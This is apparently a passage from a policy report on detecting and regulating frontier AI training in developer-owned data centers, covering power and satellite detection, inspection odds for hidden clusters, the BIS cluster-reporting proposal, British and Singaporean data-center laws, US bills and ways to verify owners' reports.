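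A developer may want secrecy for ordinary commercial reasons. Without it, landowners would raise their prices because they knew a wealthy AI company was interested, and competitors could learn about the company's plans. Developers therefore often buy land through companies with unfamiliar names and ask local officials to sign confidentiality agreements.

Vague descriptions make searches harder. According to Tom's Guide's *How to tell if Big Tech is secretly building*, filings may call a project a "technology campus" or "advanced manufacturing". Plans for a substation and backup generators are harder to disguise. A government with access to utility records could search by electrical load instead of project name.

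Data centers with on-site power plants leave less evidence in utility records. Cleanview counted about 2 gigawatts of data center capacity already running on such plants in 2026 and expected 3 gigawatts by the end of the year. Meta will power its tent-like buildings in Ohio from two 200-megawatt gas plants with no grid connection, so a utility would have no meter readings for the site. But the plants need air permits and fuel, and their heat and noise are hard to hide, as they were in Memphis.

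A national government might be better able to hide a site's power supply. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* puts the power draw of 100,000 H100s at about 130 megawatts and notes that the reactors on some aircraft carriers can produce comparable power. A private laboratory would be very unlikely to obtain such a reactor.

Taking over an existing industrial connection is more realistic. A developer that bought a factory with a 30-megawatt supply might not need to request a new connection or build a substation that people would notice. The utility could still notice a change in the site's power use, because many factories slow down at night and a training cluster doesn't. Few existing connections would be large enough for a site of several hundred megawatts.

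Developers also size projects to stay below approval thresholds. DCD's *Curtis Hall proposes temporary 49.9MW gas power plant for Cardiff data center* describes a plant just small enough not to need the Welsh government's approval. The company may have wanted a quicker decision rather than secrecy, and the plan became public anyway. But 49.9 megawatts could run about 45,000 H100-equivalent chips, enough to reach 10²⁶ operations in about two months.

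### Loads that look like training

A large, steady electrical load does not prove that a site is training AI, because cryptocurrency mines also run thousands of chips day and night. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites a US government count of 137 mines with an estimated combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts, an average of 75 megawatts each. The largest uses up to 500 megawatts. Cold storage, telephone exchanges and some factories also have steady loads.

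Some cryptocurrency mining companies now lease sites to AI developers, so a site labeled as a mine two years ago may be mislabeled today. A utility bill doesn't show whether a site runs mining machines or AI chips, though an inspector could tell at a glance.

Inference and ordinary cloud computing are harder to rule out. They can use the same buildings, generators and cooling as training, and inference can use the same chips. Inference may show less steady power use because user demand rises and falls during the day, but an operator can fill the quiet hours with other work.

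An electricity meter could help reveal a training site if it records fast enough. In a simulation by Kimpson and colleagues, a facility meter had to take at least two readings a second to pick up the rhythm of training. Commercial smart meters in the United States typically record every 15 minutes or every hour, which averages out that rhythm, so a utility's ordinary billing data can't show it.

### How small a hidden data center could be

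Researchers have recently studied whether inspectors could find data centers whose owners were breaking an international agreement on AI. Those owners would have much more reason to hide than a laboratory training lawfully today, but the physical limits on hiding are the same.

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably find facilities above about 10 megawatts if nobody tries to disguise them. A 10-megawatt site may need large cooling towers for a building of only about 2,000 square meters. This is unusual in the United States, where only 3 percent of commercial buildings below 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower. At 1 megawatt, the cooling equipment looks like that of a hospital or supermarket. At 100 kilowatts, the whole data center fits in a 12-meter container.

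The 10-megawatt limit depends heavily on one test of image-recognition software. The software found every data center above that size in the sample and missed all four below it, but four is too few to set the limit precisely. Koopmanschap and Barten also think sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100e can't be ruled out if the owner actively conceals them, although hiding the larger ones would be difficult.

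*Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) considers a developer that splits training among many small clusters. A cluster of 16 H100s uses about 26 kilowatts including cooling, roughly as much as 20 American homes. A cluster with its own meter would stand out because its load is steady day and night. In one sample of 796 buildings averaging more than 50 kilowatts, only six had a load that steady.

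Utilities have found secret electricity use on this scale before. In British Columbia, illegal cannabis growers were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours a year by the early 2010s, at up to roughly 4,000 sites by Parshall's estimate. BC Hydro compared the power entering each part of its network with the total on customers' meters to find where power was going missing, and eventually cut the theft by more than 80 percent. The comparison works less well for a developer that pays its bills, because no power is missing.

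The developer could instead put each cluster behind the meter of a larger business. If the business had to use at least five times as much power as the cluster, about 235,000 US sites would be big enough to hide 16 H100s. Inspectors would then have to visit sites at random. With N possible sites, k hidden clusters and m inspections, the chance of finding at least one cluster is approximately:

1 − (1 − m/N)ᵏ

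Completing 10²⁶ operations within two years would take about 131 such clusters. It would take about 2,650 inspections a year to have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. The US workplace safety agency carries out around 30,000 inspections a year. A run of 10²⁵ operations needs only 13 clusters, so the same chance would require about 24,000 inspections a year. Larger runs are easier to catch because the developer has to hide more clusters and involve more people who know about them.

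If an inspector can't assume the five-to-one limit, because clusters may be hidden in much larger businesses, Parshall's estimate for the 10²⁶ run rises to about 6,750 inspections a year. All these figures are based on the assumption that an inspector always finds a cluster if the site has one, and they exclude sites that generate their own power. More efficient chips would make hiding easier, because each cluster would use less electricity or the developer would need fewer clusters.

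These studies suggest that a private site at today's frontier would be very hard to hide from a government that could search utility records and inspect buildings. A run at the Biden order's threshold would be easier to hide, especially if it took a year or two. The government would also need legal access to the meter data. Parshall notes that US law gives commercial customers weaker protection against searches than it gives households.

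Suppliers' records could fill some of the gaps. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that data centers need many specialized components besides chips, so equipment makers' documents could reveal hidden sites. A company's order of 40 large generators for an empty warehouse would justify a visit, even if no permit mentioned a data center.

### Who is using the machines

Even when Epoch AI has a good estimate of a site's size, it sometimes doesn't know who uses the computers or how they are divided among users. A permit names whoever is responsible for the generators or the building, and that may not be the model's developer.

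When SpaceX agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 to Anthropic, the turbines and substations stayed in place, and little else that the records describe changed. Someone who had only the permits and satellite images would have continued to attribute the computing to xAI.

Power records can set an upper limit on how much training a site could have done if the analyst knows which chips it uses. The real amount may be far lower, because experiments and inference also use the site's electricity, and Epoch AI finds that sites' power draw typically averages only 60 to 80 percent of capacity. A government would have to question the people who run the site to learn which model was trained there and for whom.

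## What can be required of a developer that runs its own data center?

A government can require a developer to report its own machines and training runs, admit inspectors and pay for an outside audit. The United States proposed a reporting duty of this kind in 2024 but never finished it, and Britain is close to passing a law that covers large data centers run for their owners' own use. Because owners report on themselves, the government needs another way to check whether the reports are true.

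### One set of records

A developer that rents its computers can't hide a training run without deceiving the provider or persuading it to lie, because the provider keeps its own records. A developer that owns its computers and data center only has to keep its own staff from disclosing the run.

Tax figures give some idea of how much reporting by a second party matters. The Internal Revenue Service estimated that in 2014 to 2016 Americans misreported about 1 percent of wages, which employers report separately and withhold tax from, and about 55 percent of income that third parties rarely report. The comparison probably exaggerates the problem for AI, because a company with 40,000 accelerators is much easier to notice than a person paid in cash.

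In 2023, Egan and Heim left open the possibility of covering in-house computing, but thought this would probably need new legal authority. Executive Order 13984, the basis for customer screening, does not apply to a developer that doesn't sell computing.

### The cluster duty in the Biden order

Executive Order 14110 supplied some of that authority in October 2023. It directed the Commerce Department to require anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster to report it, including its location and total computing power. The duty applied whether or not the cluster had customers.

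The order set an interim threshold of 10²⁰ operations per second, counting machines in a single data center connected by links of more than 100 gigabits per second. In September 2024 BIS proposed a permanent rule, published in the Federal Register (2024), that kept the speed, raised the link requirement to 300 gigabits per second and no longer mentioned a single data center. Using the H100's 16-bit speed of 989 trillion operations per second, the threshold comes to:

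10²⁰ / (9.89 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 101,000 H100s

That many H100s need about 147 megawatts. About 40,000 of the newer GB200s would also reach the threshold, with about 84 megawatts.

Neither the order nor the proposal specified a bit length for the operations it counted, though this can determine whether a site exceeds the threshold. In September 2024, xAI had 100,000 accelerators at Colossus 1. If they were all H100s, the site was about 1 percent below the threshold in 16-bit operations and at nearly twice the threshold in 8-bit operations.

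The threshold is also high for a rule about frontier training. A cluster at the threshold, running at 40 percent of its rated speed, would complete 10²⁶ operations in 29 days. A cluster a tenth that size would take less than ten months. An owner could also split a large site into two clusters to stay under the threshold, since newer training methods tolerate a slower link between them. BIS partly covered these cases with a second trigger for any training run above 10²⁶ operations, whatever the size of the cluster.

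### What owners would have told BIS

Companies would have notified BIS every quarter of such runs and clusters, including any planned for the next six months. A developer that planned far enough ahead would therefore have given three to six months' notice of a run, probably much more than a cloud provider would have given under the 2024 customer rule.

BIS would then have sent the company questions and given it 30 days to answer. The questions had to cover the security of the training process, who held the model's weights, and the results of safety tests. The list of required topics left out the location and computing power of clusters, even though the order had specifically called for both. BIS could still have asked about them because the list was only a minimum.

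The proposal also worked better than the customer rule for sites where one company owns the chips and another uses them. Mayer Brown's *US Department of Commerce Issues Proposal to Require Reporting* (2024) describes the duty as applying to both AI developers and computing providers. If a financing company bought chips and leased them to a laboratory, the financing company would have acquired a cluster and the laboratory would arguably have possessed one. BIS might then have received two reports on the site, while the customer rule would probably have produced none.

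The proposal's main gap was foreign companies, because it covered only US persons, defined much as in the customer rule. A Paris laboratory that owned a site in Texas directly would apparently have had no duty under the proposal, although one that used a US subsidiary would have. The customer rule would probably not have covered the directly owned site either.

### The legal basis, and what became of it

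The proposal relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president prepare American industry to supply national defense. The Act allows the government to demand reports and records, take sworn testimony and inspect premises. BIS proposed to use only the reporting power.

BIS argued that the armed forces would rely on products containing these models, so the government needed to know who could make them and whether they were reliable and secure. A critic could object that Congress wrote the Act to keep factories ready for war, not to supervise AI research. But BIS's argument is a reasonable one for collecting information, which the Act expressly allows for studies of the industrial base. It would be a much weaker basis for stopping a training run, which the proposal did not include.

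The Act's penalties are weak for companies of this size. Willfully refusing to provide information carries a fine of at most $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The fine is less than the price of one GPU, though the possibility of prison might worry an executive.

The revocation of Order 14110 in January 2025 removed the instruction behind the proposal. BIS never issued a final rule, and the proposal was not on the White House's list of rules under review in early December 2026. But the Defense Production Act does not depend on the Biden order, and BIS had already used it in January 2024 to send a mandatory survey to companies it believed were developing large models. A later administration could try another survey, but BIS would first have to know which companies to ask, whereas a standing rule would require owners to come forward themselves.

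The Biden administration also tried to use federal land to impose requirements on data center owners. Under a January 2025 order, developers operating frontier data centers on federal sites would have had to report their investments and give the government access to models for national security uses. PolicyRisk's *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* explains that the leases would have included these duties. President Trump revoked the order in July 2025 and replaced it with one that speeds up permits.

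The replacement, the White House's *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure*, covers facilities that need more than 100 megawatts of new load for AI training, inference and similar work. A reporting duty could use the same definition and would apply whether the site's machines were rented or owned. But a duty imposed only as a condition of getting federal land or faster permits would miss owners who wanted neither.

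### Own-use data centers in Britain and Singapore

Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would cover data center owners without offering them anything in return. The UK government's *Data centres*, last updated in March 2026, says the bill will regulate data centers with at least 1 megawatt of computing equipment. The threshold is 10 megawatts for "enterprise" data centers, which serve only their owner's computing needs. The EU's NIS2 Directive, by contrast, excludes in-house corporate data centers from its definition of a data center service.

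With 10 megawatts, an owner could run roughly 9,000 H100 equivalents, enough to complete 10²⁶ operations in about 11 months. The British threshold would therefore cover much smaller sites than the American cluster duty. Ministers could also change the threshold as technology changed.

The lower threshold of 1 megawatt might apply to a developer that leases its building. If an investor owns the site and an AI laboratory uses it, the site does not serve only its owner's needs, so the lower threshold would apply under the government's description. This would remove one advantage of splitting a site among several companies, though the final regulations may treat such arrangements differently.

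Operators would have three months after designation to give Ofcom, the communications regulator, their name, address and contact details. They would also have to manage cyber risks and report serious incidents. Ofcom could demand information, interview staff, enter the premises and penalise operators that did not comply, including with daily fines.

Those powers exist to check cyber security. The government's description includes no requirement for owners to disclose how many accelerators they have or what they train on them, and Ofcom might face a legal challenge if it used a security inspection to find out. But the bill lets ministers add to the information that operators must provide. If a British government wanted a register of large AI clusters, it would already have the data centers' addresses and a regulator with the right to enter them.

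The bill is not yet law. According to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026), the House of Commons considered the Lords' amendments on November 24, and the Lords will return to it on December 7. Even after the bill passes, the data center provisions will need further regulations before they take effect.

Singapore has gone further by requiring licenses. Lee (2026), in *Major data centres to meet strict security, resilience rules*, reports that parliament passed a bill on October 7 that requires a data center to have one license if its computing equipment uses at least 3 megawatts and another at 10 megawatts. Because these thresholds depend on power, they could cover a developer's own site, but the government is still writing the detailed rules. The regulator can fine companies up to 1 million Singapore dollars or 10 percent of their turnover in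 the country. Like Britain's bill, the law is meant to keep services secure and running, but it also aims to make data centers more energy efficient.

### The bills in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three American bills on frontier AI that would put duties on developers. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. The MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department.

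These bills avoid the main weakness of customer screening because a duty on the developer still applies when it leaves the cloud. The evaluators could be especially useful for in-house training because they would be close enough to ask questions during a run. In their statement, Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), the sponsors also promise civil penalties and emergency powers to stop dangerous models.

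But the regulator can't send anyone until it knows that a company is a frontier developer. Google and OpenAI are easy to identify, but a new company that has bought 40,000 GPUs and announced nothing is harder to find. A duty attached to the cluster would alert the government to such a company before the company had a model. Neither the sponsors' statement nor the account by Hashim and colleagues mentions a register of clusters or buildings, so Congress might need to add one.

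### Checking what an owner reports

| Method | What it needs | Who has tried something similar |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection | A right of entry, trained inspectors and preserved records | Nuclear and workplace safety regulators |
| Outside audit | Agreed standards, full access and an auditor the owner can't easily dismiss | Financial regulators |
| Whistleblowers | Legal protection, a safe place to report and usually a reward | FinCEN |
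| Matching with other records | Chip sales and meter data that the owner does not control | Tax authorities, with employers' wage reports |

An inspector can count the chips, check that they work and compare the size of the cluster with the owner's report. Past training is harder to check, because an owner can delete or rewrite the logs. In 2023, the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that each chip occasionally save a fingerprint of the weights it was working on, and that the owner keep a full record of each declared run. The inspector would then sample some chips, match their fingerprints to the declared runs and repeat short stretches of the training to confirm that the record was genuine. The scheme would need chips whose logs the owner can't alter, and no government has adopted it.

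Inspectors based on site would see more than inspectors who visit occasionally. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps at least two inspectors at every commercial nuclear power plant and limits how long they can stay at one site, so that they don't grow too close to the staff. The evaluators in the SAFE AI Act would be in a similar position and would probably need a similar limit.

An outside auditor can partly replace the cloud provider as a second company that has seen the records. It is a weaker check in one way, because a cloud provider has its own invoices, while an auditor starts with whatever the owner hands over. The owner also usually chooses and pays the auditor. Congress could reduce that conflict of interest by having the regulator assign auditors or approve any decision to dismiss one.

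The government is already moving toward audits. The SI Force, a White House body, has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by December 31, 2026, according to Hashim and colleagues. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July, also included independent audits, with requirements that vary by the size of the developer, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). In a letter to Senate leaders published by the advocacy group ARI (2026), a coalition argued that audits must be mandatory because voluntary transparency goes only as far as companies allow. Safety auditors would not necessarily count a developer's chips or total the computation done on them, so a regulator that wanted those figures would have to ask for them.

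Whistleblowers can reveal things that no meter or invoice shows, such as an undeclared run hidden among ordinary experiments, and a frontier site employs many people who would know about one. Egan and Heim suggested paying rewards, as FinCEN does under a law that Congress strengthened in 2022. FinCEN pays whistleblowers between 10 and 30 percent of the penalties it collects in cases worth more than $1 million. Under the same formula, the Defense Production Act's $10,000 fine would yield a reward of at most $3,000, which is small for an engineer risking a career. A reward scheme for AI would need much larger penalties or another source of funding.

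Employees also can't report an undeclared cluster or training run as a violation unless a law requires the owner to declare it. Without such a law, an employee who reveals one is disclosing a trade secret.

A government could also check an owner's report against chip registries and electricity records. Suppose a developer with 40,000 GB300 GPUs reports a single training run of 10²⁶ operations over five months. At the speeds those chips usually sustain in training, they could have performed about 5 × 10²⁶ operations in that time. If the electricity records show that the site was busy throughout, the reported run accounts for only about a fifth of the operations the chips could have performed.

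The developer may have used the rest to answer users' questions or run experiments. So the gap doesn't prove that anyone lied, but it is a reason to ask for a list of the largest other jobs and perhaps to send an inspector. Power data is more useful for detecting undeclared GPUs. An owner that claims to have only 5,000 GPUs can't easily explain a site that uses 85 megawatts.

These methods work best together. A regulator can use sales and electricity records, which are cheap to collect, to decide which sites to visit, and can learn from inspectors and insiders what the machines were doing.

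### Objections, and some replies

Reporting would be a small burden. BIS estimated in its Federal Register notice that between zero and 15 companies exceeded its thresholds in 2024 and that together they would spend 5,000 hours a year on reports. With 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or two months' work for one person. The true figure might be several times higher, since BIS's estimates for other rules look too low, but it would still be trivial for a company that owns billions of dollars' worth of chips. Inspections and audits would take more time, mostly from senior engineers.

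Trade secrets are a more serious concern, because a government file with the location, security measures and plans of every frontier developer would be very attractive to foreign spies. BIS called the information "extremely sensitive" and asked for advice on how to store it, yet the proposal had companies send their quarterly notices by email. The Defense Production Act forbids the government from publishing such information unless the president decides that withholding it would harm national defense.

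The government could reduce the risk by collecting less. A register needs to list each data center's owner, location and number of chips, and the size of each large training run, but not the code or training methods. Inspectors could examine the more sensitive records on site without taking copies. Owners would also have some protection in court. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that the government may owe compensation if it discloses trade secrets that a company submitted under a promise of confidentiality.

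The Constitution also limits inspections. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court held that workplace safety inspectors need a warrant if a business refuses to let them in. They can get one without evidence of a violation if they chose the business under a neutral plan. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Court struck down a law that let police demand hotels' guest registers on the spot, because hotels had no chance to challenge the demand before complying. Courts give inspectors more latitude at closely regulated businesses such as gun dealers and mines, but a data center probably would not qualify as one, at least at first.

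A law on AI clusters could accommodate these decisions by providing for warrants and having inspectors choose sites at random or by size. Waiting for a warrant would barely affect a hardware count, since nobody can remove 40,000 GPUs in a weekend. But owners can delete logs in minutes, so the law would also have to make them preserve logs in advance.

Owners might also argue that compulsory reports violate their First Amendment right to free speech. That argument is stronger against a law that makes a company publish its opinions about risk than against one that makes it report confidentially how many chips it has.

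The government may not have enough people who understand the technology. Egan and Heim worried that regulators would know much less than the companies and might come to depend on them. For comparison, they note that FinCEN's 2024 budget was $229 million, with money for 350 staff. A regulator of in-house training would oversee far fewer companies, perhaps 15 or 20, so 100 specialists would be enough for at least five per company. Hiring them would be harder than funding their posts, because the best candidates can earn far more at the companies they would inspect.
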